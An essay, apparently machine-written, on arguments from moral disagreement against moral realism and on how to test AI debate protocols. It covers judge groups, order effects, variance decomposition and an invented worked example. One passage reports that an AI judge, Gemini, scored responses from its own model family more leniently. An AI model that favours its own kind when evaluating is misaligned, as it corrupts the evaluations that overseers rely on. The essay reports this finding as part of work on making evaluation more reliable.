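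As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Mackie's explanation does not entail that there are no moral facts. People might approve of monogamy because they practise it, whether or not monogamy is objectively good. At most, his explanation shows that we can account for variation in moral views without moral facts, so the variation gives us no reason to believe in them. If the same explanation also covered agreement, realists could not appeal to agreement either.

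To count directly against realism, disagreement has to conflict with something that realists expect. The philosopher David Wiggins supplies a premise that would do this: if something is true, people will converge on it under favourable circumstances. With this premise, the argument runs as follows:

1. If there are objective moral truths, people will converge on them under favourable circumstances.
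2. On many moral questions, people would still disagree under favourable circumstances.
3. So there are no objective moral truths about those questions.

A realist can reject the first premise by saying that some moral truths are inaccessible, but few realists want to say this about most moral truths. The second premise is about people in better circumstances than most of us, so a list of actual disagreements does not establish it.

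### The culture of honour

The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias have looked for evidence of moral disagreement that would survive under favourable circumstances. They rely on research by the social psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett into why certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. Cohen and Nisbett attribute the difference to a "culture of honour" in the South, which permits a harsh response even to a minor insult. Many early European settlers there came from herding societies, where a man with a reputation for violent retaliation was less likely to have his cattle stolen.

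Doris and Plakias argue that neither ignorance of the facts nor any other obvious distortion explains why Northerners and Southerners judge such violence differently. If so, the two groups might disagree even in ideal conditions. In a 1954 study, Richard Brandt similarly concluded that factual beliefs could not explain some differences in basic moral attitudes between the Hopi and white Americans.

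Doris and his colleagues acknowledge their conclusion is tentative. Brink holds that people who have never reflected systematically on their moral beliefs have not yet met the conditions under which realists expect agreement. Cohen and Nisbett did not test whether their subjects would still disagree after trying to make their beliefs coherent. The history of herding could help a realist, because it explains how Southerners might have come to approve of retaliation whether or not it was right.

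### Enoch's replies

Enoch questions whether every moral disagreement needs an explanation. People reason carelessly and have limited intelligence, so perhaps we should expect them to disagree and be surprised when they don't. But he does not rely on this argument, and he accepts that dismissing all disagreement this way would be dogmatic.

He puts more weight on self-interest as an explanation, and uses it to answer Mackie's comparison with science. Mathematicians usually have little to gain from whether a theorem is true. When a scientific question affects people's religious convictions or economic interests, as evolution does for creationists, they disagree about it much more. We should expect this pattern if self-interest causes much moral disagreement.

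Opponents of realism may reply that scientists at least agree on what would settle a dispute, such as the result of a particular experiment. Enoch doubts that they all do, since some creationists reject the scientific method. We could count only people who accept the method, but then we would have guaranteed the agreement. Debate organisers would do the same if they admitted only judges who already accepted one theory of ethics and then cited their agreement as evidence for it.

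Enoch's broadest reply is that the best explanation of moral disagreement depends partly on what we already believe. Someone with strong independent reasons to accept realism can reasonably conclude that people who disagree are making mistakes, while someone with strong reasons to reject it need not. Disagreement by itself is therefore limited evidence against realism, though Enoch allows that it gives some reason to doubt realism to someone who starts out undecided and finds it implausible that either side has reasoned badly.

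The argument may also rule out too much. Shafer-Landau observes that if persistent disagreement were enough to rule out objective answers, we would have to give them up throughout philosophy, including on whether moral realism is true. Mackie's defenders need to show that moral disagreement differs from the disagreement among philosophers about Mackie. Singh goes further and argues that neither agreement nor disagreement is evidence against realism.

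Disagreement could still undermine moral knowledge. Sarah McGrath argues that your belief is not knowledge if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. By this principle, a judge who votes yes on Ana's promise does not know that yes is correct if equally capable judges vote no, even if there is an objective answer. McGrath makes an exception when the dissenter is heavily outnumbered, because being an outlier is a reason to doubt that the dissenter is equally reliable. This exception may not hold when judges' errors are correlated, because a judge outvoted by nine others may face the equivalent of only one or two independent opponents.

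### If good debates left judges divided

A debate could test the disagreement about honour more directly than Cohen and Nisbett did. Researchers could recruit judges from the North and the South, run a debate about whether a man may hit someone who has insulted him, and compare the gap between the two groups before and after the debate. If both groups understood the facts and the best arguments on each side, and the gap did not narrow, a realist could no longer blame it on ignorance or on never having heard the objections.

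Removing these explanations would strengthen the case against realism. How much would depend on how confidently the realist had expected the debate to produce agreement. Suppose someone initially thinks that realism is as likely to be true as false, and that if it is false, good debates have a 30% chance of getting judges to agree. The table shows how confident in realism this person should be after each result.

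| Chance that good debates produce agreement if realism is true | Confidence in realism if judges come to agree | Confidence in realism if they stay divided |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 36% |
| 35% | 54% | 48% |

The realist in the first row expects good debates to reveal the moral truth, so divided judges would count heavily against that view. The realist in the second row thinks moral truths are hard to discover in one short debate, so neither agreement nor disagreement among the judges matters much. Parfit offers one reason to take the second position when he suggests that it is too early to give up on agreement, because people have pursued moral reasoning independently of religion for only a short time.

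Realists cannot claim the support in the first row if the judges agree but retreat to the second row if they don't. But constructivists and relativists can adjust their expectations too. If the judges stay divided, a Humean constructivist can say that their values differ, and a relativist can say that their frameworks differ. If the judges come to agree, the constructivist can point to the values that most people share. The relativist can say that the judges shared a framework all along, or, like Wong, that any adequate morality has to meet some of the same needs.

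The three views can each accommodate many patterns of agreement and disagreement because they are about what makes a moral verdict correct. They predict how people will vote only when combined with assumptions about how easily people discover moral truths, how similar their values are or how many frameworks they have. When a prediction fails, a defender of the view can give up one of these assumptions and keep the view.

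### Evidence that would shift the balance

An experiment would be more informative if researchers checked these assumptions separately and people committed to predictions before seeing the verdicts. For example, if judges with nothing at stake were as divided as the rest, self-interest would be a much less plausible explanation of the disagreement.

Realists who appeal to vagueness also make a prediction that a debate could test. Critics such as Don Loeb and Folke Tersman point out that competent people should be able to recognise a question with no definite answer and then stop taking sides. If the ballot offered "no definite answer", the most capable judges should choose it more often as the debate went on. If they remained confident on opposite sides, vagueness would explain the split poorly, unless realists could also explain why those judges had missed it.

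Some realists hold that people who seem to disagree about morality actually have the same moral values. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* criticises one version of this claim. The claim would fail if judges agreed on all the facts and their verdicts still followed differences in their values.

The best evidence for realism would be agreement that shared values, shared interests and shared errors could not easily explain. Suppose panels of judges from several societies, all with comfortable incomes, separately hear debates about Singer's argument on famine relief. At first nearly everyone rejects it, for reasons that differ between societies. After the debates, nearly everyone in every panel accepts that they must give away most of their money, whichever debater argues for it. Self-interest would have pushed them all the other way, and an error from one society would be unlikely to appear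 in all the others. A Humean could reply that the judges had all cared deeply about strangers from the start but had not seen what followed from this. That reply would be weak if nothing they had said or done before the debates showed such concern.

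## How to test a debate protocol without settling the metaethics

A developer deciding whether to train an AI system on debate verdicts cannot wait for philosophers to agree about realism. But testing a protocol under realism, constructivism or relativism takes mostly the same measurements, and the views differ only on which verdicts to compare afterwards. One experiment can therefore test the protocol under all three, if it records enough about the judges and the question.

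The test would use about twenty moral questions. Ana's promise could be one of them, and a few should be easy, such as whether she may stay in bed. If a judge saw only the question about the flood and voted to break the promise, we could not tell whether the judge takes promises lightly in general or just thought this one was weak.

### What to ask before the debate

The judges first answer questions about their values, such as whether a promise still binds when breaking it would help other people more. They also answer questions about the relevant facts, such as whether a night in an unheated hall is likely to cause serious harm. The organisers then sort the judges into groups by their values, using a rule they wrote in advance.

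Carro and colleagues ran the factual half of this test in 2026 without telling the debaters what the judges believed. The half on values also needs to hide the judges' values from the debaters. If debaters could tailor their speeches to each group, the groups might vote differently because they had read different arguments.

Questions about promises may also make judges think harder about promises. The organisers can reduce this effect by asking the questions a week or more before the debate and mixing in unrelated ones.

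Every judge should give her verdict in the same format. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies with 719 participants and found that people's view of which of two actions is morally better can reverse when researchers ask for it in a different way. If some judges rated each option and others chose between them, the two groups might disagree for that reason alone.

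The organisers also have to specify whose reasons the question is about. They could ask a random half of the judges what they themselves would have most reason to do in Ana's place, and the other half what Ana has most reason to do, after describing her values. If the judges' own values predict their verdicts just as well in both halves, many of them are probably ignoring the wording.

### Both orders, and some repeats

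Each judge reads the same two written cases in both orders. The debaters write their cases independently so that the organisers can swap them. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that designs that show each order to different people cannot alone accurately measure how far framing affects moral judgements. Opposite order effects in different judges would cancel out in the totals, much as GPT-5-nano's did across legal cases.

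A gap of a week or two would make judges less likely to repeat a verdict they remember. The organisers could also write a matched version in which Lena has promised to drive a colleague to his daughter's graduation. A graduation may matter less than a wedding, so each version should come first half the time.

Researchers have already asked people to judge moral cases repeatedly, though without debates. *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes two experiments, with 30 and 82 participants, in which people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks and decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) used five sessions and presented six of its kidney cases twice in each. Repeats within a session can reveal momentary inconsistency, while repeats across sessions can also reveal changes over several days. In the 2025 study, 404 participants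 completed at least three sessions but only 132 completed all five, so a test with two sessions is more practical.

Some judges should read the same order both times, with the same gap, to show how often verdicts change by chance.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) shows how common such changes can be. GPT-4.1 judged which of two fixed responses was better on 500 prompts, then judged them again with the same instructions and with randomness set to its minimum. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. Of the 105 outcomes that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so they nearly cancelled out.

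Yorke measured the effect of new instructions by taking the share of outcomes that differed between two sets of instructions and subtracting the average share that changed when each set was run again. Organisers of a debate test can measure the effect of order the same way. They need to rerun each version of the protocol, because the share of outcomes that changed on a rerun ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% across Yorke's eight sets of instructions. A low share doesn't guarantee quality. When GPT-4.1 had to give its verdict without any reasoning, it became much more consistent, but it also called a tie on 43.5% of prompts, up from 18.5%.

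The test needs one more group of judges, who read a neutral summary of the facts instead of a debate. Comparing them with the other judges would show what the debate itself contributed.

### Splitting the variation

The results will contain thousands of verdicts that differ for several reasons at once. Generalisability theory, which educational researchers use to study exam marking, offers a way to separate those reasons. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) contrasts it with classical test theory, which treats all error as a single quantity. Generalisability theory divides the error among sources such as the marker, the exam question and the occasion.

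The organisers can compare verdicts given under conditions that differ in only one respect. If the same judge reads a debate twice in the same order and answers differently, the cause is chance or something the organisers did not vary. If she changes her verdict more often when the order changes, the extra changes are due to order. Differences between judges with similar values are due to the individual judges, and any further difference between the average verdicts of two value groups is associated with the group. With several questions, the organisers can also distinguish a judge who is lenient about promises in general from one who departs from her group on a single case.

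*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied this method to three AI judges that assessed the safety of 141 responses. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on its own.

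In Messing's calculations, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. A debate test therefore needs enough repeats to measure chance variation, but beyond that, the budget is probably better spent on more judges and more questions. On a multiple-choice exam for AI models, however, Messing found that most of the uncertainty came from the choice of questions, so organisers should run a small pilot before assuming their own test will resemble either case.

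Messing and *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) both point out that this kind of breakdown does not show whether the verdicts are correct.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Two hundred judges each read the debate about Ana's promise in both orders, giving 400 verdicts. Based on their earlier answers, 100 are "need-first" judges, who think the greater need usually overrides a promise, and 100 are "promise-first" judges, who think it usually does not. No judge chose the "no definite answer" option on the ballot.

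| Value group | Yes both times | No both times | Changed with the order | Yes verdicts, averaged over orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need-first | 80 | 10 | 10 | 85% |
| Promise-first | 20 | 70 | 10 | 25% |

We can split the variance into three parts by counting each yes as 1 and each no as 0. The average is 0.55, so the total variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The group averages, 0.85 and 0.25, are each 0.3 away from the overall average, so differences between the groups contribute 0.3² = 0.09, or 36% of the total. A judge who said yes once and no once has a variance of 0.25, and 10% of the judges did this, so changes within judges contribute 0.025, or 10%. The remaining 54% comes from differences between judges in the same group.

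Suppose 4% of a separate set of judges also changed their verdicts after reading the same order twice. Chance would then account for about four of the ten percentage points, and order for the other six.

The two groups are 60 points apart, yet group membership explains only about a third of the variation in votes. Ten need-first judges voted no both times, and 20 promise-first judges voted yes both times. These 30 judges may have other values that the questionnaire missed, or they may have misunderstood the case. Attributing the whole split to the difference between the groups would overlook them.

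The minimum error rate is the share of verdicts that disagree with the majority in each comparison class. Realists compare all 400 verdicts with each other. These split 220 yes to 180 no, so at least 45% are wrong. If relativists treat each value group as sharing a framework, at least 15% of the need-first verdicts and 25% of the promise-first verdicts are wrong, or 20% on average. If each judge was answering about her own reasons, a Humean constructivist compares only the two verdicts from the same judge. Twenty judges changed their verdict when the order changed, so at least 20 of the 400 verdicts, or 5%, are wrong.

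If the question was about Ana's reasons instead, the floor is 45% for the Humean too, and for a relativist such as Harman.

| View | Verdicts that share a correct answer | Fewest that can be wrong | Most that can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | All 400 | 45% | 55% |
| Moral relativism, one framework per group | The 200 in each group | 20% | 80% |
| Humean constructivism, each judge's own reasons | The two from each judge | 5% | 95% |
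| Humean constructivism, Ana's reasons | All 400 | 45% | 55% |

Each floor is only the lowest possible error rate, as the last column shows. Under Humean constructivism, 5% of the verdicts are wrong if all 180 consistent judges correctly worked out what their own values imply, and 95% are wrong if none of them did. A developer who adopted that view and advertised a 5% error rate would be reporting the best case as if it were a measurement. Realism has the highest floor here but the narrowest range, because a single correct answer leaves only two possibilities.

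To narrow the range, the developer needs evidence from outside the vote, and the questionnaire may provide some. If need-first values support yes and promise-first values support no, then the Humean's error rate is also 20%, because the same answer is correct for every judge in a group. The more a constructivist uses the values each group shares to explain the gap between the groups, the less they can excuse the dissenters within each group.

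### What each view predicts

The organisers can learn more by changing the test and seeing how the verdicts change. We can derive predictions from the three views only if we assume something about how well the judges do. For the table, we assume that the protocol works, so judges mostly reach whatever answer a view counts as correct. We also assume that the question has a definite answer, that relativists assess each speaker by that speaker's framework, and that, for the constructivist, each judge is answering about herself.

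| Change to the test | Moral realism | Moral relativism | Humean constructivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct factual mistakes | Verdicts move towards one answer | Verdicts move together within each framework, but the gap between frameworks may narrow or widen | Each judge moves towards what her own values support, so the panel may agree more or less |
| Compare only judges with matching values | They agree no more than other judges do | They agree closely if they share a framework | They agree closely |
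| Swap the order | No change beyond chance | No change beyond chance | No change beyond chance |
| Lengthen the debate | The gap between value groups closes | The gap levels off where frameworks support different answers | The gap levels off where judges' values support different answers |

If the question is about Ana's own reasons and the judges know what she values, the constructivist's predictions match the realist's.

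The same result can look like progress on one view and decline on another. In the invented example, suppose the promise-first judges had overestimated how upset the friend would be. After the organisers correct this, the share of yes verdicts in that group rises from 25% to 45%, while the need-first group stays at 85%. The realist's floor falls from 45% to 35%, but the relativist's rises from 20% to 30% because the promise-first group is now almost evenly divided.

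A relativist need not conclude that the correction did harm. If the promise-first framework supports yes once the facts are right, 75% of that group's verdicts were wrong before the correction and 55% after it. Organisers who track floors over time should therefore also check which way the verdicts are moving.

Relativists and constructivists make similar predictions, so the test can distinguish them only by including people like Mina. A good debate should lead her to follow her strict rule about promises if accepted norms are the standard, as relativists hold, and to drop it if Street's constructivism is right. Finding enough such people would require a far more detailed questionnaire than the one described here.

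### Failures on every view

Some results count against the protocol whichever metaethical view is true. In the invented example, an order effect of six points remains after subtracting chance. Because judges could choose "no definite answer", some of the verdicts that changed with the order are wrong on every view, unless we score them by values or outlooks that the debate itself has changed.

A verdict that changes when the same case is repeated unchanged is an error for the same reason, though a less serious one if it happens only on close questions. Yorke found that when GPT-4.1 had first called a tie, a rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% when it had strongly preferred one response. A judge should not be used if its verdict changes on whether Ana may stay in bed, though changes on the flood case might be acceptable.

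If judges split widely on whether Ana may stay in bed, that is also a failure on all three views, because realists, constructivists and relativists can all expect the same answer to be correct for nearly everyone.

The organisers should also test the judges' grasp of the facts after the debate. If many judges still think the strangers might freeze to death, although according to the transcript nobody's life is in danger, the debate has failed at a task that requires no agreement about ethics. It has also failed if a different side wins when the debaters swap sides.

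A protocol doesn't have to avoid these failures completely to pass. The organisers should decide before the test how often each failure is acceptable, and compare the debate with the neutral summary. If 10% of judges change their verdict when the speeches are reordered, but 20% change it when the paragraphs of the summary are, the debate may still be the better method.

The 60-point gap between the value groups cannot go on the common list. It shows a high rate of error if the same answer is correct for all the judges, but otherwise a good protocol might produce exactly that gap.

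### One verdict or one for each group

A developer who pools all the verdicts in the example will report that yes won with 55%. That hides that 75% of the promise-first verdicts were no. The result also depends on recruitment. With 80 need-first judges and 120 promise-first judges, yes would get 49% and lose, even if each group voted in the same proportions as before.

People who label data for AI systems face the same choice. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) cites work by Davani and colleagues showing that majority voting can erase important differences between annotators, and extends their argument to experts.

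In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists completed a 90-minute training session and then rated 360 AI responses to mental health messages on eight scales. One scale measured how well the AI made its limits clear. Of the responses that Expert A rated 4 out of 5 on this scale, Expert C rated 96% a 2.

In later interviews, Expert C explained that a response earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A thought it was enough if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which matches neither standard.

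Consistent disagreement between judges is not always principled. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three AI models grade 3,000 AI messages from simulated conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. The models' disagreements followed clear patterns. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked only 9.7% of the responses to people in crisis as failures, compared with 26.7% for GPT-5.4-mini and 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also scored responses from its own model family almost a point higher, on a scale from 0 to 5, than the other two judges did.

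Keeman and Keeman conclude that giving the three models equal weight would carry Gemini's leniency into the final score. They compared the judges with only one psychologist, who had helped design the scales and had rated only about 11 of the crisis responses. This comparison is weak evidence of exactly how lenient Gemini was, but the finding that Gemini favored its own model family does not depend on the psychologist's ratings.

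Expert C and Gemini would look alike in a table of variances, since each gave scores that differed from the others' in a consistent direction. Messing suggests that a large overall difference of this kind is a reason to recalibrate or remove a judge. This would be good advice about Gemini, but it would also mean recalibrating or removing Expert C, who was applying a defensible rule. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the scores. Expert C could state a rule that explained the ratings, while no reasonable standard of safety would favour responses because of the company that made them.

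The organisers of a debate test can look for similar evidence. They could ask promise-first judges to state the rule they follow, then check whether it predicts their verdicts on new questions. If it does, there is a case for reporting the group separately. If the verdicts instead depend on the order of the speeches, or favour debaters from the judge's own model family, reporting the group separately would present a judging fault as a moral view.

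A realist loses no information when results are reported by group, because readers can calculate the overall percentage from the group totals but can't work out the group results from the overall percentage. The groups need to be large enough to limit sampling error, which could move the yes shares in the example by six to eight points in either direction even with 100 judges in each group.

Training is harder because a developer has to decide which debater to reward. Jafari and colleagues recommend methods that learn from experts' disagreements without reducing them to a single label. In a debate, that might mean training separate judges for each value group, or giving no reward when groups whose views have been measured well reach opposite verdicts. Withholding the reward avoids imposing one group's values on the other, but the system would learn nothing from the moral questions that divide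 people most. A realist might reasonably object that this gives up on questions that have correct answers.

### How the test can mislead

A questionnaire that measures values poorly puts some judges in the wrong group. If it misplaces 20% of each group, the yes shares in the example become 73% and 37%, and the relativist's floor rises from 20% to 32%, even though no judge has changed their vote. The gap between the groups also shrinks from 60 points to 36, which could make values seem less important than they are.

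Mistakes on this scale are plausible. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found that people's verdicts on dilemmas about sacrificing someone were about as stable as their answers to two standard moral questionnaires. So the answers that organisers use to explain verdicts may be as unstable as the verdicts. Giving judges the questionnaire twice before the debate would identify those whose group is uncertain.

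A questionnaire can also predict verdicts too well if its questions nearly repeat the case being judged. For example, answers about whether someone may break a promise to give a lift in order to help four strangers will match the verdicts on Ana's case. The questions should be about promises and need in other settings, such as loans or work.

Choosing the groups after seeing the verdicts is a more serious problem. If ten questionnaire items are unrelated to the verdicts and each is tested independently at the usual 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem to predict them. Messing compares unreported choices in AI evaluations with p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that gives the result they want. Messing also cites a study of research that used AI models to label data. It found that deliberately choosing the model and instructions could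 reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

Writing down the grouping rule beforehand prevents this. If the organisers don't know which values matter, they can look for groups using half the moral questions and test them on the other half. The frameworks that Jafari and colleagues describe would need such a check, because the psychiatrists explained their standards only after they had finished rating. Their explanations fit the scores, but the scores could have partly shaped them.

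Errors in recording answers can also produce false effects. Yang and colleagues had pairs of AI judges debate which of two responses was better, and some pairs' accuracy rose by around 30 percentage points after the first round. But the software had recorded any first-round answer it could not read as a vote for response A, and nobody had kept the original answers. The judges may have learned from each other, or the software may have read more of their later answers correctly. In a debate about Ana, such a default could look like a preference for whichever side the ballot listed first. The organisers should keep every original answer and count unreadable ones separately.

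A debate may also change the judges' values, which would distort the groups if the organisers measured values only afterwards. In the example, 20 promise-first judges voted yes both times. Suppose the debate had persuaded them that the greater need matters more, and they said so in a questionnaire at the end. If the organisers sorted the judges by those answers, the need-first group would have 120 members, of whom 87.5% voted yes, and the promise-first group would have 80, of whom about 6% voted yes. The relativist's floor would fall from 20% to 10%, even though every verdict is the same.

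The organisers should therefore use the earlier answers to form the groups, and repeat the questionnaire straight after the debate and again some weeks later. The judges who read only the neutral summary should answer it at the same times, because some people's answers will change over time whatever they read. If the debate judges change their stated values more than the others do, the difference is an estimate of the debate's effect. It would still not show whether the debate gave judges new values or helped them recognise values they already held.
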